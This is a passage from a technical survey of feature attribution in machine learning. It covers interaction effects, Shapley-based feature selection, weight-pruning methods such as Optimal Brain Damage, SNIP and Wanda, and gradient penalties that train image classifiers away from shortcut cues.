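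ProxySPEX also works on parts of a model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured accuracy on 120 American history questions after each ablation. They used either LASSO or ProxySPEX on the same data to choose which heads to keep. The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on the remaining 111 questions, whether the layers were early, middle or late. Since both methods used the same ablations, the likely reason is that single-head scores such as LASSO's leave out information a search could use. The test is small, though, and each question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

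Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the later layers. Part of this may come from the experiment's design, because after removing heads, the researchers scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer. This makes each head's effect depend on how many others are present.

ProxySPEX also found redundancy among training examples, using 300,000 models that other researchers had each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. Some near-identical training images had a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who scored two such images separately could conclude that neither matters.

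### Interactions near the intact input

Random masks like those SPEX uses hide about half the input. Ablation usually removes one unit from the intact input, where interactions may be much stronger. Deng and colleagues measured how the pairwise interaction depends on m, the number of other visible inputs, averaging over sets of that size.

In one study, researchers cut images into 16 by 16 patches and tested standard image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. Interactions between two patches were strong when less than 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were visible, and weak when around half were. They call this a representation bottleneck. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in vision transformers and in language models such as BERT. It also reports that the pattern appeared early in training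 in image classifiers.

Their explanation is that a network gets a weaker learning signal where there are more possible contexts. With n inputs, they derive a signal proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

C(n − 2, m), the number of sets of m other inputs, is largest when m is about half of n − 2. The derivation assumes that the gradients of the interactions average to zero, and the curves match the measurements only when n is replaced by a smaller number. The explanation could also be simpler. The measure averages positive and negative effects before taking the absolute value, so strong interactions that change sign between contexts would cancel out, and middle values of m have the most contexts.

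Single-input scores that fit well under random masks may not predict the effects of small deletions from the intact input. When more than 90% of the patches are visible, deleting one patch can substantially change the ablation score of another.

### Training a network to interact more or less

Deng and colleagues also tried to change the interactions directly. They show the network a share r₂ of the patches, then a smaller share r₁ drawn from the same patches, and compute

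Δu = average of [ f(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) f(S₁) ]

The larger set has r₂/r₁ times as many patches, so the scaling cancels the patches' separate effects and leaves their interactions, mostly those with a context of about r₁. One added loss strengthens these interactions by training the network to classify images from Δu alone. The other weakens them by making classification from Δu as uncertain as possible. Both losses changed the strength of interactions in the intended range.

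The researchers trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 to favour interactions in small, medium or large contexts, and accuracy changed little. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all nine networks stayed within 2 percentage points of that from normal training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.7.

Robustness to adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to cause an error, changed much more. Deng and colleagues attacked small fully connected networks they had trained to favour interactions in large contexts. On census data with 12 inputs, accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 7% for a five-layer network and from 39% to 2% for an eight-layer one. On data about television commercials, it fell by about 5 percentage points for both networks. In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues also report that networks trained to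 favour small contexts generalise better and resist attacks better, but fit their training data less well.

Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how their inputs interact, so a designer cannot use test accuracy to decide whether single-input scores are safe to follow. The experiments also suggest that reducing interactions near the intact input need not lower accuracy much, at least in small image classifiers. Whether reducing them makes attribution scores more accurate is a separate question.

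### Gradients of standard and robust models

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, seems to improve one kind of attribution score, the input gradient. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a framework called DiffROAR to test the common assumption that inputs with large gradients are the ones that carry information about the label. On four image classification benchmarks, the assumption often failed badly for standard models but held reasonably well for adversarially robust ones.

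Nobody knows exactly which pixels are informative in ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore designed BlockMNIST, a dataset based on handwritten digits, so that the informative features are known, and used it to compare the gradients of standard and robust models. They also prove that, for a simplified version of the dataset, the gradients of a standard network with one hidden layer fail to highlight the inputs that carry the signal in a given example.

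A gradient can fail in this way even without interactions. Suppose the signal, +1 or −1, appears in either a or b, and the other input is 0. The function f = a + b always gives the right answer, but its gradient is always 1 for both inputs, so ranking inputs by gradient cannot locate the signal. Using the gradient as a training target is worse. If an annotator marks the zero input as irrelevant in each example, the penalty of Ross and colleagues shrinks the weight of b in some examples and the weight of a in others, although the model needs both. Gradient times input would be correct here, since it gives the zero input a score of 0.

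The advantage of robust models is consistent with Günther and colleagues' result that gradients are informative when a function has low slopes and little curvature, and with the finding that interactions in large contexts make a network easier to attack. But these results are about different networks, and none of them establishes that robust training helps because it weakens interactions.

### Salience and suppressor variables

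An input can improve a prediction without being informative by itself. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ measures only the noise. The best prediction of the signal is x₁ − x₂, so removing x₂ makes the prediction worse, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. A faithful attribution method should give it a nonzero score, but that score is not evidence that x₂ is associated with the signal. An annotator who marks x₂ as irrelevant and penalises the model for using it will put the noise back into the prediction.

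Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether attribution scores reflect what a model has learned or only what stands out in an image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the class, but it could act as a suppressor if the network detected it and subtracted it from the animal underneath. The third had no watermarks.

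Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The attribution scores barely reflected this difference. With five methods, including integrated gradients, the watermarked area scored roughly twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in these scores, while the version the network had learned from explained only 2 to 3%. Networks trained without any watermarks gave the watermark the highest scores.

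A further test suggests that some of these scores depend on how the image is stored. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with large numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, which doesn't change how the pictures look. The networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area a lower score than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. This is expected of a method that multiplies gradients by the distance from a baseline of zero, because changing which pixels have large values changes their scores. In a second study, of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave lightness more credit in brighter images, however the network had been trained.

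Clark and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that the scores are largely independent of the model. Networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when tested on the first version, so the watermark did affect their outputs and some attribution to it was correct. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a high score can reveal a shortcut. A loss that penalised the score on the watermark would be about as large for a network that had learned the shortcut as for one that had not. Comparing accuracy on images with and without the shortcut distinguished the two kinds of network much more clearly.

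### Model properties and model size

Single-unit scores are most reliable when a model mostly adds up separate pieces of evidence, as DistilBERT does for short film reviews. They are less reliable when the answer requires combining facts or when several parts can do the same job. In language models, ablation scores can be too low because other parts compensate for the missing one (self-repair), and gradients can vanish when attention saturates. Adversarial robustness makes gradients more trustworthy, but the evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

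The largest model of known size in these interaction experiments has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. *ProxySPEX* gives the size of its HotpotQA and DROP model as 8 billion in one place and 3 billion in another, so that model's size is uncertain. The experiments on training with interaction losses used much smaller networks.

It is also unclear how interactions change as models grow, since most of the experiments use a different task for each model. An exception is a single prompt that Kang and colleagues gave to both Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI. It was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Both models answered wrongly about nine times in ten, but different words and interactions caused their errors. In GPT-4o mini, the main cause was a four-way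 interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley". In the Llama model, many words in an irrelevant final sentence about stretching counted against the right answer, and deleting that sentence raised its accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

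## Selecting input variables and pruning weights by importance score

The simplest way to search with attribution scores is to delete the lowest-scoring units, such as tests used in a hospital's risk estimate or weights in a network. One-shot methods score the units once and make all their deletions from that ranking. Other methods delete a few units, score the rest again and repeat. When units interact, the two procedures can keep very different sets of units.

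### Scoring a variable over a dataset

A score for a single prediction doesn't show whether a variable is worth collecting, so selection needs scores that cover a whole dataset. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001, shuffles one column of the data table and measures how much the model's error rises:

PIⱼ = error(data with column j shuffled) − error(original data)

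Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across rows and measures how much the model's error rises. Each row gets a realistic value, but one that belongs to another row. The model isn't retrained, so the score measures how much that particular model relies on the variable. When variables overlap, the score depends on which of them the model uses. Suppose the label equals a variable with a variance of 1, and the table contains two identical copies of that variable. If a model uses only one copy, that copy scores 2 (in mean squared error) and the other scores 0. If it averages the two, each scores ½. If it averages k copies, each scores 2/k², so ten copies score 0.02 each, and someone who deletes every variable below 0.1 loses the whole signal.

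The other common method averages each variable's absolute SHAP values over many rows, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Averaging over data also helps with XOR, whose inputs had a Shapley value of 0 at (1,1) with a fixed baseline. If the inputs are two independent fair coins and other rows supply the absent values, each input's SHAP value is +¼ or −¼ in every row, so its average absolute score is ¼.

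However, a model can depend on a variable even if that variable's SHAP value is zero on all the data. SHAP usually fills in absent variables without regard to the present ones, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with a function of two variables whose data lie on a ring. The function changes with both variables, but its values off the ring make the SHAP value of one variable zero at every point on the ring.

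To fix this, they shuffle each column separately and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. They prove that a variable with a small average score on these rows has little effect on the model. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, even if its values are far from the true ones. A small score therefore justifies removing a variable, though a variable with a large score may also be unnecessary. For example, if a model averages two identical copies of a variable, both get sizeable scores because the model depends on both, but a retrained model would need only one.

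### The Shapley axioms and selection

Shapley values are popular in large part because they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms together. For variable selection, the value function v(S) can be the predictive performance of the variables in a set S. Efficiency, also called completeness, means that the scores add up to the performance of all the variables together. Symmetry gives equal scores to variables that contribute equally to every set, and the null-player axiom gives zero to a variable that never contributes. Additivity means that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

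Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) that these axioms may work against the goals of selection. In one of their counterexamples, a set of variables is worth as much as its best member, just as the fare for a taxi shared along a single road depends only on the farthest stop. Suppose three variables are worth 3, 7 and 10 on their own. All three split the first 3 units of value equally, the second and third split the next 4, and the third gets the last 3, so the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The third variable alone achieves the full 10, yet the two superfluous ones receive 40% of the credit.

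Ordinary data can have this structure. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a chain in which x₂ is x₁ plus noise, x₃ is x₂ plus noise, and the label is x₃ plus noise. Alone, x₁, x₂ and x₃ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the label's variance, and an earlier variable adds nothing once a later one is known. This is the taxi problem with fares of 1, 2 and 3, so the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6.

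In both examples the ranking puts the right variable first, but duplicate predictors can make the ranking itself wrong. If a predictor worth 10 appears twice, alongside an independent one worth 4, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Selecting the top two variables would keep both copies, for a total of 10, when one copy and the independent predictor would give 14. With three copies, each scores 3⅓ and the weaker predictor ranks first.

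The axioms produce these errors directly. Efficiency divides up the full set's performance, although the search will discard part of that set. Symmetry gives two copies of a variable the same score, but a selector should keep only one. The null-player axiom excludes only variables that are useless in every context, so it doesn't exclude a redundant variable, which is useful whenever its substitute is missing. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a variable's importance should depend on all possible submodels. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), methods that choose a set instead of dividing credit have a more suitable symmetry: if the best set contains one of two interchangeable variables, swapping it for the other gives an equally good set. These methods don't seem to satisfy any counterpart of efficiency or additivity.

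Zheng and Raskutti keep the Shapley framework but replace the average over contexts with the minimum. In their chain, this gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, which lead to the right selection. The method assumes what they call null monotonicity, that a variable which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR violates this assumption because each input adds nothing alone but determines the output once the other is present. The minimum is 0 for both inputs, so the method discards both. It also discards both copies of a duplicated variable, since each adds nothing when the other is present.

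### Standalone, interaction and dependence parts

A low score can mean that a variable is useless or that another variable can replace it, and a high score may depend on a partner. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split scores into parts that show which is the case. They define the predictive power v(S) as the variance of the label that the best possible prediction from S explains. Their main example is the LOCO score (short for "leave one covariate out"), which is the loss of predictive power when someone removes variable j and refits the model. They show that

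LOCOⱼ = v(j) + Var(h) − Dep

The standalone part, v(j), is what the variable achieves by itself. To find the interaction part, one fits the best model of the form g_j(x_j) + g_rest(x_rest), which allows interactions among the other variables but none with j. The remainder h is whatever the full model predicts beyond this sum. The dependence part comes from the statistical relation between the two terms of the sum:

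Dep = Var(E[g_j | x_rest]) + Var(E[g_rest | x_j]) + 2 Cov(g_j, g_rest)

The two variances measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution, and the covariance measures whether the contributions rise and fall together.

For XOR with two independent fair coins, neither input predicts anything alone, so v(1) = v(2) = 0. The best additive model always predicts ½. The remainder h accounts for all of the label's variance, and Dep is 0 because g₁ and g₂ are constant. For two identical copies of a variable that equals the label, either copy explains everything, so v(1) = v(2) = 1 as a share of the variance. An additive model is already perfect, so h is 0. The sum could be t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂ for any t, and then

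Dep = t² + (1 − t)² + 2t(1 − t) = 1

The total is therefore the same whichever additive model one fits, but how it divides into variances and covariance depends on t. König and colleagues prove that the terms of the additive model are unique only under assumptions that exclude exact copies.

| Scores of either variable, as shares of the label's variance | Standalone | Interaction | Dependence | LOCO | Shapley value of v |
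|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two fair coins | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Two identical copies | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although XOR needs both variables and one is enough when they are copies. LOCO scores differ between the cases, but LOCO gives a copy a score of 0, as it does pure noise. Only the separate parts show that a copy is both valuable and replaceable, so a selector should remove one copy and then check the other again.

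Dependence between variables can also raise a variable's score. In an example by König and colleagues, homework adds four points to an exam result and a review session adds two, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. These effects cancel, so attendance alone doesn't predict the result. Yet adding attendance to a model that already uses homework raises the explained variance from 2.25 to 3, even though the variables don't interact. A search that ranked variables by their standalone scores would discard attendance.

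On a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acidity had a LOCO score near zero although it was one of the best standalone predictors of quality. Much of its information overlapped with that of volatile acidity. Residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores, but this was due to its cooperation with other variables, mainly because sugar and density are positively correlated and have opposite relations to quality. Using LOCO scores to judge how well each variable predicts quality on its own would therefore underrate citric acidity and overrate residual sugar.

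The decomposition needs only three extra model fits per variable, but it explains a ranking and doesn't choose a set of variables. It can also give more detail than variable selection requires. König and colleagues construct two datasets in which each of two variables explains half the variance alone and both together explain all of it. One dataset has no interaction and no dependence. In the other, interaction and dependence each account for about a quarter of the variance and cancel out. The difference matters to a scientist, but the best set of any size is the same for both datasets.

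### Comparisons on real datasets

Most of the recent evidence on Shapley-based selection comes from researchers proposing their own methods. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) ranks variables by several methods on nine real datasets, trains a random forest on the top 20%, and reports that its own Shapley-based method performs best. Zheng and Raskutti report that their minimum-based selection is more accurate and stable than LOCO and the Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero. Theoretical work is more critical. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that Shapley values may give irrelevant variables nonzero importance, which undermines their use in selection. *Feature Importance* finds that correlation distorts both Shapley values and LOCO scores, so LOCO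 isn't a safe substitute.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets, with five sizes of selected set and five prediction models. None of the methods ranks variables by Shapley values, so the benchmark leaves open how well that ranking works. Variables chosen by random-forest importance or a single decision tree gave the most accurate predictions overall. The F-test, which scores each variable separately by its linear relation to the label, was among the top four for accuracy and was the most stable, meaning that it chose similar variables across resamples of the data.

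The test did surprisingly well for one that ignores interactions. Variables like the inputs of XOR, which are useless alone, may be rare in tabular data. This would fit Enouen and Liu's report that additive models often suffice there. Or finding such variables may take more data or computing time than the benchmark allowed.

LOCO and the two stepwise search methods were slow and ranked near the bottom for accuracy. Their low accuracy is weak evidence against them, because the benchmark stopped each method after one hour and completed the selection at random. Backward elimination, which repeatedly removes the least useful variable, timed out in up to 47% of runs.

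A further test added columns of random noise and counted how many of the selected variables were original. A method that removes redundant variables did worse than random selection in this test. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it discards original variables that duplicate each other but keeps noise columns because they duplicate nothing. So this measure can penalise a method for handling redundancy as intended.

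### Second derivatives for pruning weights

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, so it is an ablation with a baseline of zero. A network has far too many weights to test each deletion with a separate run. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, instead estimate the effect of all deletions from the shape of the error E around the trained weights. If the weights change by δw, the error changes by approximately

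ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ, with i ≠ j in the last sum

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to weight i and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to weights i and j. Training has brought the error to a minimum, so the gradients are close to zero and the first sum drops out. The last sum contains the interactions. LeCun and colleagues drop it too, because a network with n weights has about n² such terms. Deleting weight k means a change of −wₖ, which leaves the score

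sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

A large weight can have a low score if changing it barely affects the error. The procedure is to train the network, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrain it, and repeat.

Hassibi and Stork (1992) keep the interactions in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*. They also let the remaining weights adjust to each deletion, and choose the adjustment that raises the error least. With H for the full matrix of second derivatives, the score of weight q and the best adjustment are

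L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹ e_q

where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. If H has no off-diagonal entries, L_q is the same as the score from Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights stay where they are.

A linear model with two correlated inputs shows the difference. Suppose both inputs have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, both weights are 1, the model fits perfectly, and E is half the mean squared error. Then h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of ½, which is exactly how much E rises if that weight is deleted and the other is left unchanged. But deleting both raises E by 1.9, almost twice the sum of the scores, because the interaction between the weights adds 0.9.

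Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each weight a score of only 0.095, because the other weight can rise from 1 to 1.9 and compensate for most of the deletion. Adding these scores gives an even worse estimate for deleting both weights, 0.19, when the error actually rises by 1.9. After the first deletion, the remaining weight's score becomes ½ × 1.9² = 1.805, which added to 0.095 gives exactly 1.9. Keeping the interactions between weights makes the score right for the next deletion, but one still has to recompute the scores before the deletion after that.

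Hassibi and Stork report that, for a small network trained on XOR, their method always deleted the correct weights, while Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weights sometimes failed. Their method requires the inverse of H, which has n² entries for a network with n weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights.

### One-shot pruning and layer collapse

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) went in the opposite direction with *SNIP*, which prunes a network once, before any training. The method runs one batch of data through the randomly initialised network and scores every weight by

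sⱼ = |wⱼ ∂L/∂wⱼ| / Σ |wₖ ∂L/∂wₖ|

SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, divided by the total over all weights so that the scores add up to 1. This is gradient times input applied to weights instead of inputs. Optimal Brain Damage could drop the gradient term because training had made the gradient nearly zero, whereas SNIP depends on the gradient being large. SNIP then keeps the highest-scoring weights from the whole network and trains only those.

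At high levels of pruning, pruning by a single ranking of all weights can remove every weight in one layer while leaving others nearly intact. No signal can then pass from input to output, so the network can't be trained. Tanaka, Kunin, Yamins and Ganguli (2020) analyse this failure, which they call layer collapse, in *Pruning Neural Networks without Any Data by Iteratively Conserving Synaptic Flow*. They prove that in networks built from ReLU-like units, signed scores of the form weight times gradient have the same sum in every layer, so layers with more weights have lower average scores. SNIP takes absolute values, which breaks the exact equality, but they observed the same relation between layer size and average score. A global ranking therefore tends to empty the largest layer first.

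SynFlow scores weights without using any data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the summed output. This score is the combined strength of all the input-to-output paths through that weight.

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, with every weight equal to 1. The first layer has 1,000 weights with one path through each, so each scores 1. The second layer has 10 weights with 100 paths through each, so each scores 100. The scores in each layer add up to 1,000. Someone who ranks the weights once and keeps the top ten will keep the whole second layer and delete the whole first.

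If one deletes weights one at a time and rescores after each deletion, the first deletions still come from the first layer, but each removes a path through a second-layer weight and so lowers that weight's score. When only 100 first-layer weights are left, ten for each hidden unit, the second-layer weights score 10 instead of 100. When each hidden unit has one incoming weight left, all the scores are equal and deletions can come from either layer. If a hidden unit loses its last incoming weight, its outgoing weight's score drops to 0 and that weight is deleted next. From then on, each lost path means two deleted weights, so five complete paths remain when ten weights are left.

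Tanaka and colleagues prove that re-scoring the weights after each round of deletion avoids layer collapse whenever it can be avoided, provided that the scores are positive, every layer has the same total score, and no round deletes weights whose combined score reaches that total. Re-scoring helps because the last weight in a layer then carries the layer's entire score, so no weight elsewhere scores higher. In practice they use 100 rounds of deletion.

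A pruned network can stay connected and still be inaccurate. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared SNIP, SynFlow and similar methods. All beat random pruning, but none matched the accuracy of deleting the smallest weights after training. Shuffling which weights were deleted within each layer, while keeping the number of deletions the same, left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The scores were therefore useful for deciding how many weights to delete in each layer, but not which ones.

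### Interactions in pruned language models

Pruning methods for large language models usually work on one layer at a time, so they can account for interactions between weights within a layer but not between layers. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon to minimise the change in each layer's output on sample texts, and adjusts the remaining weights as it deletes others. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, which needs less computation because it only multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input and makes no adjustments. When the goal is to minimise the change in a layer's output, this score ranks a neuron's incoming weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would. Including interactions hardly helped when half the weights of LLaMA-7B were deleted, as perplexity, a measure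 of prediction error, rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. *Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger benefit when 70% of the weights were deleted, with a perplexity of 85.77 for Wanda and 26.30 for SparseGPT. Both methods normally delete the same share of every layer, which rules out layer collapse but may not be the best way to distribute the deletions. When Yin and colleagues varied the share from layer to layer, Wanda's perplexity fell to 24.55.

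### What re-scoring can and cannot repair

Re-scoring works best when variables or weights are redundant. Deleting one of two interchangeable variables or weights raises the score of the other, as it did for the inputs of OR, and re-scoring detects this change. It also detects when the weights in a large layer become more important, relative to the rest of the network, as their number falls.

Re-scoring weights takes fairly little compute, because one backward pass gives a new gradient for all of them. Re-scoring input variables with LOCO requires training a new model for every remaining variable in every round, which is one reason backward elimination so often ran out of time in *SelectArena*. Removing the wrong variable also does more harm than removing the wrong weight. Other weights can compensate for a deleted weight, as Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment shows, but a model can't recover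 information from a test that the hospital no longer performs unless another variable contains it.

But re-scoring can't reverse an earlier mistake. The F-test detects no relation between either input of XOR and the label, so the first round may well delete one of them. The other input then becomes useless, so its low score in the next round is correct.

A search can keep a poor set of variables even when all its scores are right. Let the label be a + b, where a and b are independent with a variance of 1, and let c be the label plus noise with a variance of 0.2. With all three variables available, c adds nothing, so backward elimination correctly deletes it first. If only one variable can then be kept, the search has to choose between a and b, which each explain half the variance, although c alone would have explained 91%. Cover and Van Campenhout proved in 1977 that no such step-by-step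 procedure always finds the best set of a given size, because the best single variable need not belong to the best pair. Only a search through all the sets is guaranteed to find it, and 30 variables have more than a billion subsets.

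## Training image classifiers to ignore irrelevant pixels

Deleting a variable from every example rarely works for images, because the same pixel may show a hospital's tag in one X-ray and lung tissue in the next. Designers who want a network to ignore cues like the tag therefore mark the irrelevant pixels in each image separately and add a term to the training loss that discourages the network from using them.

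### Penalising gradients at marked pixels

The full loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 has three terms:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k for image n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, Aₙd is 1 if an annotator marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the weights θ small, which tends to make the network's function smoother.

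Ross and colleagues' main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4 by 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the shade identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to about the level for ordinary digits. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the network's behaviour, because the test randomised the shortcut and measured accuracy.

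In the same work, Ross and colleagues trained networks on 5 by 5 images in which two rules each predicted the class perfectly. One was whether the four corners had the same colour, and the other was whether the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. When training penalised gradients at the corners, the large gradients moved to the top-middle pixels, and Ross and colleagues concluded that the network had switched rules. This evidence is weaker because the penalty acted on the gradients themselves. Switching took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every training batch contained some of them.

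The penalty strength, λ₁, is hard to choose. Researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out images contain the same shortcut, the most accurate network may be the one that relies on it most. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much higher, the network does no better than random guessing.

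They also tried training without annotations. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. One round was enough to recover normal accuracy on Decoy MNIST. Someone still has to decide which network relies on the right pixels, because the procedure would penalise a legitimate cue as readily as an irrelevant one.

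### Scores for groups of pixels and averaged gradients

A gradient penalty treats each pixel separately. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the gradient with a score for a whole group of pixels, including the interactions among them. The method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the signal in every layer into β, which comes from the chosen group, and γ, which contains everything else. The group's score is β at the last layer. CDEP adds the absolute difference between this score and a target to the training loss. The target is zero for an irrelevant patch.

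Scoring groups of pixels makes it possible to discourage a cue that occupies the same pixels as the object. In ColorMNIST, each digit class has its own colour during training, and the test images have inverted colours. No mask can separate colour from shape. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry only colour, to make the network rely on combinations of pixels, which can carry shape. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over thirty runs. Random guessing would give 10%.

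| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

All three penalties solved Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is always in a corner. Only CDEP beat guessing on ColorMNIST, with 31% accuracy. With the expected-gradients penalty, the network reached 10% accuracy only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer for every image.

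Rieger and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half the benign images contain a colourful patch and none of the malignant ones do, so networks learn to associate patches with benign lesions. CDEP raised the AUC on test images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.88. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate for that method, and they could not search widely for better settings.

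Expected gradients, the third method in the table, comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It is integrated gradients averaged over many baselines, which are themselves training examples:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The average runs over training examples x′ and over values of α between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients needs too many gradient evaluations per image to repeat at every training step, so Erion and colleagues draw a single x′ and a single α each time and let the errors average out over training. This needs only one extra gradient evaluation per step.

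They used the scores to encourage smoothness instead of marking pixels, by penalising the difference between the scores of neighbouring pixels, summed over the image. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%. But when they added strong noise to the test images, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. The same penalty on plain gradients did not achieve this. With a weaker penalty, which lowered accuracy by at most 1%, both the attribution scores and the plain gradients gave only a small improvement.

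Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin-lesion comparison because they found it too slow and it used too much memory. Erion and colleagues repeated the measurement while training the whole network, and found that expected gradients ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. CDEP had been fast in the original experiment because Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers and computed their outputs in advance. CDEP is likely to take less time and memory if one needs scores for only a few groups of pixels and retrains only the last layers.

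### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

Suppose a marked pixel x is always 0 or 1 in the training data and reveals the class. Let the network's logit, the number it converts into a probability, be

z = 10 tanh(10(2x − 1)), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The tanh function is almost flat except near its centre, so z is close to −10 at x = 0 and close to 10 at x = 1, and rises steeply in between. The table compares this curve with a straight line through the same two points. With two classes, the gradient in Ross and colleagues' penalty is (1 − 2p) times the slope of z. Here, that is almost exactly equal to the slope, apart from its sign.

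| | Straight: z = 20x − 10 | Flat at both ends: z = 10 tanh(10(2x − 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at x = 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Probability at x = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| Slope of z at both points | 20 | 0.0000016 |
| Penalty per image, with λ₁ = 1,000 | about 400,000 | about 0.000000003 |

The two functions make the same predictions on the training data and rely equally on the shortcut, but the penalty is almost zero for the second.

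The choice of output also matters in this example. If the penalty used the gradient of the probability rather than the log probability, the straight function would have a gradient of only 0.0009 at both points, because the probability is already close to 0 or 1. The penalty would then be below 0.001 before the network had changed. Ross and colleagues report that the log probability worked best in practice.

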